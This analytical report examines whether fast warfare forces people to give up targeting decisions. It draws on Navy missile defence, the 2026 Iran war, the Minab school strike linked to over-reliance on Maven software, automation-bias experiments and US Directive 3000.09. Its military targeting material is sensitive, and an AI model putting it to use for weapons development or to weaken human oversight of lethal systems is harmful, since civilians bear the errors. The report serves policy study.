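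Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he could see an incoming Houthi missile one to two minutes out, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Jeremy Robertson, captain of USS Carney, said he had 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish". Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* that Carney's crew had to work out in that time whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could reach it, and then make sure nobody was standing on deck.

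These accounts suggest that 10 seconds per approval is a fair assumption. They also show people making decisions about missiles that flew twice as fast as the one that left no time in the worked example. Early detection and the small number of missiles made that possible. On 26 December 2023, USS Laboon and jets from a carrier shot down 17 drones and missiles in ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. Some may have arrived close together, but the overall rate was far lower than eight missiles in a minute.

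Most of the weapons were also slow. Cooper said US forces had shot down 480 Houthi drones in 15 months. A drone flying at 50 metres per second can leave a crew almost 20 minutes to decide, and Robertson's crew found some targets predictable enough to shoot with the ship's five-inch gun and save missiles. But CBS News reported that crews often had only seconds to decide about drones too, so they probably detected some drones late.

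It's harder to know how much judgment a captain can exercise in nine seconds. By the time he has to decide, software has tracked the missile and calculated where an interceptor could meet it. He can check a few facts and refuse to fire, but he may tend to accept whatever the screen shows, a habit known as automation bias. Robertson said he needed "100% confidence" in his officers and in the ship's systems. That confidence has to come from training and testing months earlier.

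On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At Mach 0.9 a missile covers that mile in six seconds, less time than either captain said he needed for a decision, so the crew had almost certainly put the gun in automatic beforehand. *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) notes that this was the gun's first use in the conflict. Over several months, then, crews had stopped every other missile aimed at them farther out, where an officer still had time to decide.

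### Iranian salvos in 2026

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran brought heavier attacks. On 4 May, Iran fired missiles and drones at the destroyers USS Truxtun and USS Mason as they passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Neither was hit, and other air defences helped protect them (The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of "Project Freedom"* (2026)). Three days later, Iran attacked both ships and a third destroyer with missiles, drones and small boats. US Central Command said no ship was hit (Schuler's *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (2026)).

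The attacks continued in early September, when Iran targeted an American warship with ballistic missiles twice in two days, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026). Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026) reported Iran's claim that it had hit two destroyers. The American military had denied similar claims in May.

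These reports are good evidence that the defences as a whole worked, but weak evidence about automation. USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic (2026), *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. faced scores of missiles and drones and spent 40 days in combat (Hlad (2026), *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). These totals don't show how quickly the missiles arrived. A crew may have time to approve every shot if it shoots down four missiles over several months, but almost certainly not if it shoots them down in half a minute.

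President Trump made a much larger claim, that Iran fired 101 missiles at a single aircraft carrier and that all of them were shot down. Osborn (2026), in *U.S. Navy Ship Defenses*, repeats it without independent confirmation. At 10 seconds each, one person would need almost 17 minutes to approve 101 shots. If the missiles came in one salvo, most of the shots must have been fired in automatic modes or approved in groups, but if they came over several weeks, we can't infer anything about automation from the number. To settle this, the Navy would have to publish how many missiles were in the air at once, when the ships first detected them and which mode each weapon was in.

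### How far the argument extends to attacks on land

A ship defending itself on the open sea is an unusually favourable case for automation. Few civilians are nearby, and the object an interceptor destroys usually has nobody in it. Almost nothing but a missile skims the waves at close to the speed of sound, so software can recognise one from its speed, height and course. If the crew waits too long, it may lose the ship and everyone on board. These features help explain why rules on autonomous weapons often make exceptions for defensive systems.

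The case is already weaker near a coast. Prengaman and colleagues describe tests in which a layer of air trapped the radar's beam close to the water, so echoes from several hundred miles away appeared to come from nearby. Whitely notes that an attacker can also hide among ordinary air traffic. In his invented battle, the hostile aircraft comes out of a crowded stream of airliners, and the ships treat it as friendly until it turns.

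Defences on land are also short of time, but they have more people around them. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, a skeleton crew with two Patriot batteries intercepted them. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in US history, according to Fox News' *Ayatollah's arsenal vs. American firepower*. A ballistic missile is as distinctive over Qatar as over the sea, so the case for an automatic mode is nearly as strong there. But airliners use the same sky, and debris can fall on a city. Systems that shoot down rockets just before they hit a tank pose a similar problem, since they have even less time and infantry may be standing next to them.

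Attacking a truck differs from defending a ship against missiles because speed, height and approach don't distinguish a military truck from a civilian one. In the earlier example of an area search, a zone with 200 civilian trucks produced more false targets than real ones. Unlike a missile, a truck also has people in it. If the operator hesitates for ten seconds, she may lose the target, but the delay doesn't put a ship and its crew at risk.

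Attackers rarely face a deadline as short as a ship defending itself does, either. Suppose a mobile launcher drives off ten minutes after firing. That leaves little time to find it and bring a weapon within reach, but a ten-second approval once it is found uses less than 2% of the ten minutes. During one deployment, USS Spruance both defended itself against incoming missiles and launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets. Its crew may have had only seconds to stop the incoming missiles, but the Tomahawk strikes didn't require anyone to choose a target that quickly.

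Attackers can also control their timing. The operator with ten drones needed 15 seconds to study each picture and ran out of time because all ten arrived within a minute. If she sends them 15 seconds apart, she can look at every target. Spacing them out gives the enemy longer to take cover or shoot them down, which may be a good reason to send them together. But she can weigh that risk before launch, whereas a ship's captain can't control how far apart the enemy's missiles arrive.

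## Does a faster war require people to give up attack decisions?

Speed forces people to give up individual firing decisions only when an incoming weapon would arrive before anyone could make them. Attackers mostly set their own pace. Approving a target takes seconds, but checking what it is can take hours, so a force that wants to attack faster saves the most time by shortening the checks, even if a person still approves every strike. Officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry have said that checks were shortened in this way before an American strike hit an Iranian school in February 2026.

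### Imposed speed and chosen speed

Sometimes an enemy forces a defender to act fast, as when a missile will reach a ship half a minute after appearing on radar. But an attacker chooses its own pace when it decides how many targets to hit and how soon.

The two differ in what would happen if a person took another minute to decide. The ship would be on fire, but a fuel depot would still be standing, probably until the next day. A rocket launcher preparing to fire at the attacker's troops falls in between, because the attacker could wait but might lose soldiers.

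Even when the enemy sets the pace, slow human decisions aren't always why a defense fails. On 1 March 2026, a day after the US war with Iran began, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US Army Reserve soldiers. The Army found that American and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's weapons but never detected this drone, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Automating the decision to fire would not have stopped an undetected drone. A soldier who survived told Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones.

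### The argument that the faster side wins

The argument for speed usually relies on the OODA loop, a model of combat in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that finishes this cycle first has an advantage, because the situation has changed by the time the slower side acts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomy in weapons, accepts this premise in an April 2026 paper. The argument is convincing for two gun crews shelling each other, but speed matters less in an attack on a bridge, which can't move.

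The next step in the argument is that software can shorten the cycle, and there is good evidence for this, mostly for observing and orienting. For example, CSIS reports that in Ukraine AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that once software has sped up everything else, the human decision is the slowest step left. Suppose a reconnaissance drone takes 5 minutes to find a vehicle, analysts take 8 minutes to check what it is, and an officer takes 10 seconds to approve the attack. An FPV drone then flies 10 km at 25 metres per second, which takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The whole attack takes just under 20 minutes. Removing the officer saves less than 1% of that time, while halving the check saves 20%. Even if software cut finding and checking to 10 seconds each, the officer's approval would take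 only about 2% of the total time, because the flight would take most of it.

ARI quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who made a similar point in 2016. He wrote that in many applications a person could authorise each target "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay", because homing weapons already steer themselves.

The argument that a force will lose if it keeps people in attack decisions holds only if the delay does more harm than the mistakes those people would prevent. A strike on the wrong target can kill people who had no part in the fighting, and it wastes a weapon and leaves the intended target intact.

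Waiting also gives an enemy who has seen the first strikes time to hide whatever can move. But an attacker can decide quickly about mobile targets, such as launchers, and still take another day to decide about a building.

Eric Schmidt and Mark Milley, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, support faster, more autonomous warfare. They have argued that AI could simulate tactical approaches thousands of times and so drastically shorten the time between preparing an operation and carrying it out, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* Schmidt has a commercial interest, since his company makes the Hornet strike drone. Faster planning doesn't require people to give up approving targets, but the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reported.

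### Target production in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best-documented case of fast targeting with AI. US Central Command (CENTCOM) used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and helps staff find and rank targets. In earlier wars, staff could need hours to list proposed targets and check that each one served the operation's aims. Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

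American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners can build up a target list long before a war, so people did not necessarily choose targets at that pace, but somebody still had to check them all beforehand.

The United States and Israel largely chose the speed, since they decided when to begin. They had a military reason to strike hard on the first day, because Iranian launchers that survived that day could fire at American bases. But that reason applies much less to a building that had stood in the same place for years.

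The sources support the claim that AI helped CENTCOM strike a very large number of targets quickly, but they contain much less evidence about accuracy. ARI notes that there were documented targeting errors in the same operations. No one has published the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, or a comparable figure for slower campaigns.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

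Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the Iran school strike comes from officials who anonymously described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had not released its findings by mid-October, when The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, though other officials said it had been all but complete for months.

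The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by about 2017 and a football field the next year, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. The main database continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

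The New York Times reported that targeting staff used an image about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the football field, so perhaps the image was older than reported, or nobody examined it closely.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* lists several causes that officials gave Bloomberg. The order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some CENTCOM personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

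None of this establishes that AI chose the school. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, makes the same point and adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, says people kept the final authority over what to attack. The wrong entry in the database was years old and could have misled planners who had no AI. The officials claim only that some people expected the software to perform a check that it did not perform.

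A person could have done that check. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams look for civilians around proposed targets and suggest ways to attack that would endanger them less, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site. In a hypothetical case where an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target with recent images and public maps, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. A force that chooses the date of its first strike can usually set aside a day for this.

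Software could also speed up the checking. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Several targeting experts have suggested that software could also compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person.

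Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab school strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike fits the American definition of semi-autonomous, since people selected the site and the missiles only flew to it. It would therefore have satisfied a rule that only required a person to choose each target.

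### Manpower as a third pressure

Armed forces also automate because they are short of people, which is easy to mistake for being short of time to make decisions. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military's central aim for the future battlefield is to take soldiers out of direct combat. It calls this an "existential necessity", because Russia has far more soldiers and Ukraine has little time to train new ones. Machines also don't get tired, cold or frightened as soldiers do. Ukraine would have all these reasons to automate even if the fighting were slow. Its officers still want people to decide whether to engage, even in their long-term plans.

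American experience with Maven shows how the two pressures can be confused. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the system helped the Army's 18th Airborne Corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. It also reports that 20 people could match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Because the staff also shrank about a hundredfold, the saving in time may be the saving in labour expressed another way.

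A practical test is whether extra people would solve the problem. The operator whose ten drones all arrived within a minute could not study ten pictures for 15 seconds each, but three operators could. Extra officers would not help a ship's crew that has 2 seconds to decide about a missile.

Ukraine is automating interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that chase attacking drones and ram them or explode beside them. First, somebody detects the attacker, usually by radar, and assigns an interceptor to it. A pilot then launches the interceptor, flies it close enough to see the target on video, and guides it to the target. According to 24tv.ua, Ukraine's defence ministry says existing technology automates up to 95% of this process, so the operator only chooses the target.

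It is unclear from the account whether the 95% refers to steps, working time or something else. If it refers to working time, a ten-minute interception would occupy the operator for only 30 seconds, so in principle she could handle 20 interceptions in the time that one used to take. But each interceptor still needs about as long to reach its target, so most of the gain is in manpower. Nikita Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, likewise says that autonomous functions help one operator control more drones, as well as helping the drones resist jamming.

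As long as the operator chooses each drone to be shot down, the interceptor isn't an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Choosing each one becomes difficult in a large raid. If 20 drones arrive together and she spends 30 seconds on each, she won't get to the last one for almost ten minutes. At 50 metres per second, it could fly nearly 30 km in that time. Ukraine could add operators or let her approve attacks on a whole group at once, as a ship's officer can.

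As with missiles, group approval is easier to justify here than in an attack on vehicles, because nobody is inside the target. Some of the technology is still unfinished. The European company Alta Ares and the Ukrainian manufacturer General Cherry recently agreed to put automatic guidance on an interceptor called Bullet, but they still have to integrate the software and test it.

### What experiments show about supervisors

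A supervisor improves a fast attack only if she notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias makes that less likely. It can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Officials seem to describe an error of omission at CENTCOM, where staff apparently took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

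*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how about 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested, and whether the advice was right.

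People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after getting AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew a little more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, though, since the advice was often right. Participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by trusting an adviser. Consistent with this, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

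Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
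| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. They also paid more attention to testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain these differences, or the kind of person who goes to West Point may. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar.

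The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time is doubtful. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The comparison contains 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer the person had already got right. If keeping that answer counted as rejecting the advice, the figure greatly overstates people's distrust of AI.

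Neither experiment isolates the effect of speed. In the larger study, harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice, but those rounds both added time pressure and hid parts of the aircraft. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A drone operator may see the software's box around a truck before she forms an opinion, which could make her more likely to accept it. Neither experiment measured omission, the error that most resembles what officials say about Minab.

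More reliable software may make supervision worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. When software is almost always right, supervisors have little reason to check it closely and may miss its rare errors.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. A supervisor therefore needs enough time and information to judge whether to trust the system.

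### The five-second proposal

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. Commanders could waive the requirement for a mission if they notified Congress, but they would have to justify leaving out the human decision.

Giving a person five seconds to decide on each attack slows the attacker very little. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 125 m in that time, and one person could spend five seconds on each of 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half. An attacker who can't spare five seconds per target should have to explain why.

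What a person can do in five seconds is much less clear. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven seconds. One of the two studies it cites tested how quickly drivers in automated cars could work out what was happening around them. A driver needs to know where the other cars are, but someone approving an attack on a truck may need to know who is inside it, which can take far longer to find out.

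ARI also says that an operator with ten seconds or less can't understand a recommendation and override it, which makes the difference between manual and automatic operation meaningless. Five seconds is well within that range. ARI acknowledges the difficulty and calls its proposal a minimum that makes judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it. But if ARI is right about ten seconds, the rule would often give the operator a veto without enough time to decide whether to use it.

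A veto would also do less than ARI suggests. A weapon that fires after five seconds unless somebody stops it is still autonomous under the US definition, so the rule would not make semi-autonomous operation the default, as ARI says it would. Only a requirement to wait for approval, however long that took, would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Over a jammed link, the operator might not be able to use the veto at all.

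ARI's main examples come from the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado, and the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person took a deliberate step. In the second case, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The officer had either forgotten that it would or never known. A short delay might have let someone cancel that launch, but Patriot would probably qualify for ARI's exemption as a time-critical defence.

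The proposal fits best where an attacker has seconds to spare and the supervisor can see the mistake, such as a drone that has selected a bus. It would not have helped at Minab, because a supervisor with five seconds would have seen a target that the military's database listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

ARI also wants the Pentagon to certify AI systems before it buys them, with a written record of their training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Maven's image software was trained early on with images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly when the military used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine in 2022, until engineers added images from there. Users could have learned about that gap in advance from such a record. CENTCOM's staff could also have learned whether Maven was designed to catch outdated intelligence, and so known to compare the Minab entry with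 a recent picture themselves.

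## What do the rules require when the link fails or time runs short?

Under US policy, a weapon may finish attacking a target that a person selected, even after its control link fails. A weapon that would pick a new target counts as autonomous, and three senior officials must approve it before engineers fully develop it and again before troops use it. Most defences against missile salvos do not need that approval. These rules come from Directive 3000.09, which covers only the US armed forces. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

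### Lost links in the 2012 and 2023 editions

The first edition of the Department of Defense's directive, from 2012, covered lost links in one sentence. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, the system "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets" or groups unless a person had already selected them. Under this rule, the drone in the truck attack could have flown on to the truck but could not have switched to a fuel tanker parked beside it. Meeting the requirement was one of the conditions for using the ordinary approval procedure, so a weapon that didn't meet it could presumably still have gone to senior review.

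The Department of Defense left that sentence out of the 2023 edition. A drone that starts its own search when the link fails still needs senior approval, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review only if they have no mode meant to operate autonomously.

The two editions differ more on mistakes. The 2012 sentence concerned what the weapon does, while the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon concerns what it is intended to do. If a drone's link fails and its lock slips from a military truck to an ambulance, the design looks deficient under the old wording. Under the current wording, the weapon is still semi-autonomous and the slip counts as a failure, because nobody intended it to choose the ambulance. The directive still lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch noted, and it also lists jamming. Engineers have to reduce the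 resulting unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives, but the directive doesn't define those levels.

The current edition also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon whose link is jammed can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

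Suppose a commander allows a drone to search a two-kilometre square for fifteen minutes, and jamming cuts both its control link and its satellite navigation. If the drone can find its position by comparing the ground with stored images, it may keep searching until the time runs out. Otherwise, it can't determine whether it is still inside the square, so it has to break off the search.

American rules do not require a weapon to stop just because it loses its link. Blaze, the Latvian interceptor, destroys itself when it loses contact, which is more cautious than those rules require. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, described the directive as ensuring that these weapons "allow for termination". That is true of weapons whose operators supervise them. The directive requires other weapons to stop themselves in certain circumstances, which helps only if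 their software recognises those circumstances.

The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided ones as an example. So it probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact. If the manufacturer adds target lock, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and has to meet the directive's testing requirements.

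### The exemptions for defence

An autonomous weapon does not need senior review if it defends a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, it must let its operator step in and select only materiel (broadly, equipment rather than people) as targets. A ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode fits this description.

The directive doesn't specify how many seconds make an attack "time-critical" or how many missiles make it a "saturation" attack. The supersonic missile that left a ship's crew 2 seconds to decide was clearly time-critical. One slow drone that the crew can watch for twenty minutes probably fits neither term, although a hundred arriving together might count as saturation.

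Supervision is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because the speed that justifies the exemption also leaves the operator almost no time to stop a mistaken engagement. The directive sets no minimum time that the operator must have to intervene.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is looser. It also requires supervision and materiel targets, but it doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. An automatic gun on a drone boat could therefore be exempt from senior review even if its targets approached slowly. This is odd because the boat has no crew to protect.

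The rules do not exempt attackers who must act quickly. A weapon that finds mobile launchers by itself needs senior approval even if each launcher will drive away within ten minutes.

The next table applies the 2023 rules to some familiar cases.

| Weapon | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers to impact | Probably outside the directive | No |
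| Drone that flies on to a truck its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches for any military truck after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun firing automatically at a missile salvo | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Automatic gun defending a drone boat against other boats | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Automatic gun that selects soldiers attacking a base | Autonomous | Yes |

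Weapons in the "No" rows that fall under the directive still need testing, trained operators and a legal review.

### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the review before fielding.

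Before development, they check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they need test results from realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

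The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so reviewers can accept advance control alone if they think it sufficient. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and calls for policy to emphasise the judgment people exercise before they deploy one. It argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. That is a good reason to want weapons that work without a link, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide how old a commander's decision can be before it no longer fits what the weapon finds.

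Jamming can also increase the number of reviews. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the reviewers approved. On the Ukrainian front, drones and jammers changed frequencies within months, and engineers had to keep retraining their recognition software. If every update needed two approvals, the software would always be out of date. Reviewers can avoid this by approving a range of expected changes at the start, but then they approve some versions that nobody has tested.

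The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Commanders in the field need specific approval to operate a weapon autonomously outside the exemptions, or to modify one to do so. A unit that keeps losing drones to jamming therefore can't decide by itself to switch on an area-search mode.

It is unclear how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did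 not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

Monitoring matters because the directive requires it for autonomous weapons that go through senior review. But the GAO's sample was small and included tools that are not weapons and some projects at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. These caveats do less to explain the staffing shortage at the Pentagon division that helps teach the principles. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, which left one person for every hundred or more projects.

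### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The updated directive must be consistent with the chain of command and with a policy of faster AI adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum doesn't specify whether senior review is one of those barriers.

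It also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system operates and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while jamming cuts it off, so a strict reading would make it harder than it is now to approve an area search beyond radio contact. But the Pentagon could also count corrections made between flights, and almost any drone would then meet the requirement.

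Gallego warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. His concern is reasonable because spoofing and decoys are already common in Ukraine, though his letter gives no example of an enemy using them for this purpose.

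The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new edition appears to have become public by early December. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report on talks held that month, still described the January 2023 text as current policy. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

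CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider revision that would count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a rule that covers only drones and missiles does little to correct a target list that is wrong before launch. If the Pentagon classified Maven as part of a weapon system, it would have to test how the software handled outdated intelligence, the problem officials described after the Minab school strike.

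Time pressure is also changing the other reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo meant to put counter-drone systems into use sooner. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should grant interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Commanders have to weigh the danger of delay as well as that of using the system.

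The memo does not change the rules for using these systems, and its reasoning is sound where drones are already hitting bases. But an automatic counter-drone gun may well qualify for the directive's defensive exemption, so it could skip senior review. The main checks left would then be the safety and legal reviews, which the memo shortens.

### The April doctrine and the human in the loop

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 is official guidance on how the armed forces choose what to attack. A new chapter on the future of targeting states that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That statement is a forecast and doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive.

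Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious. Forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine also states that relying on AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them. The Joint Staff said the changes came from a process lasting several years, so they may not be a response to the war with Iran.

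Phalanx and the Ship Self-Defense System select and engage targets without a person approving each shot, and the directive allows them to. Asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second statement may be literally true, because the two systems fire according to measurements such as speed and course, which needn't involve AI.

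The assurance therefore describes how the Pentagon says it uses AI now, but it isn't a rule. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in department policy. The 2023 edition doesn't contain it either. The April doctrine uses the phrase, but to describe current systems.

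### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' separate drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wanted the command to begin work by 1 October.

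It is unclear whether Congress must first pass a law. Vincent writes that it must. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the command's budget and buying powers may need legislation. The National Law Review article is more convincing because it cites the statute and a precedent, the Space Command that Trump re-established in 2019.

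The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. Many of these could be ordinary remote-controlled drones, so its name is poor evidence that the Pentagon has decided to let weapons choose their own targets. A proposal in the Senate's defence bill may matter more for human control, because it would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. Under the directive, the Pentagon's separate testing office sets standards for those tests and judges the results for the weapons it oversees. A command meant to field drones quickly would have a conflict of interest if it took over that job.

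### Anthropic's refusal

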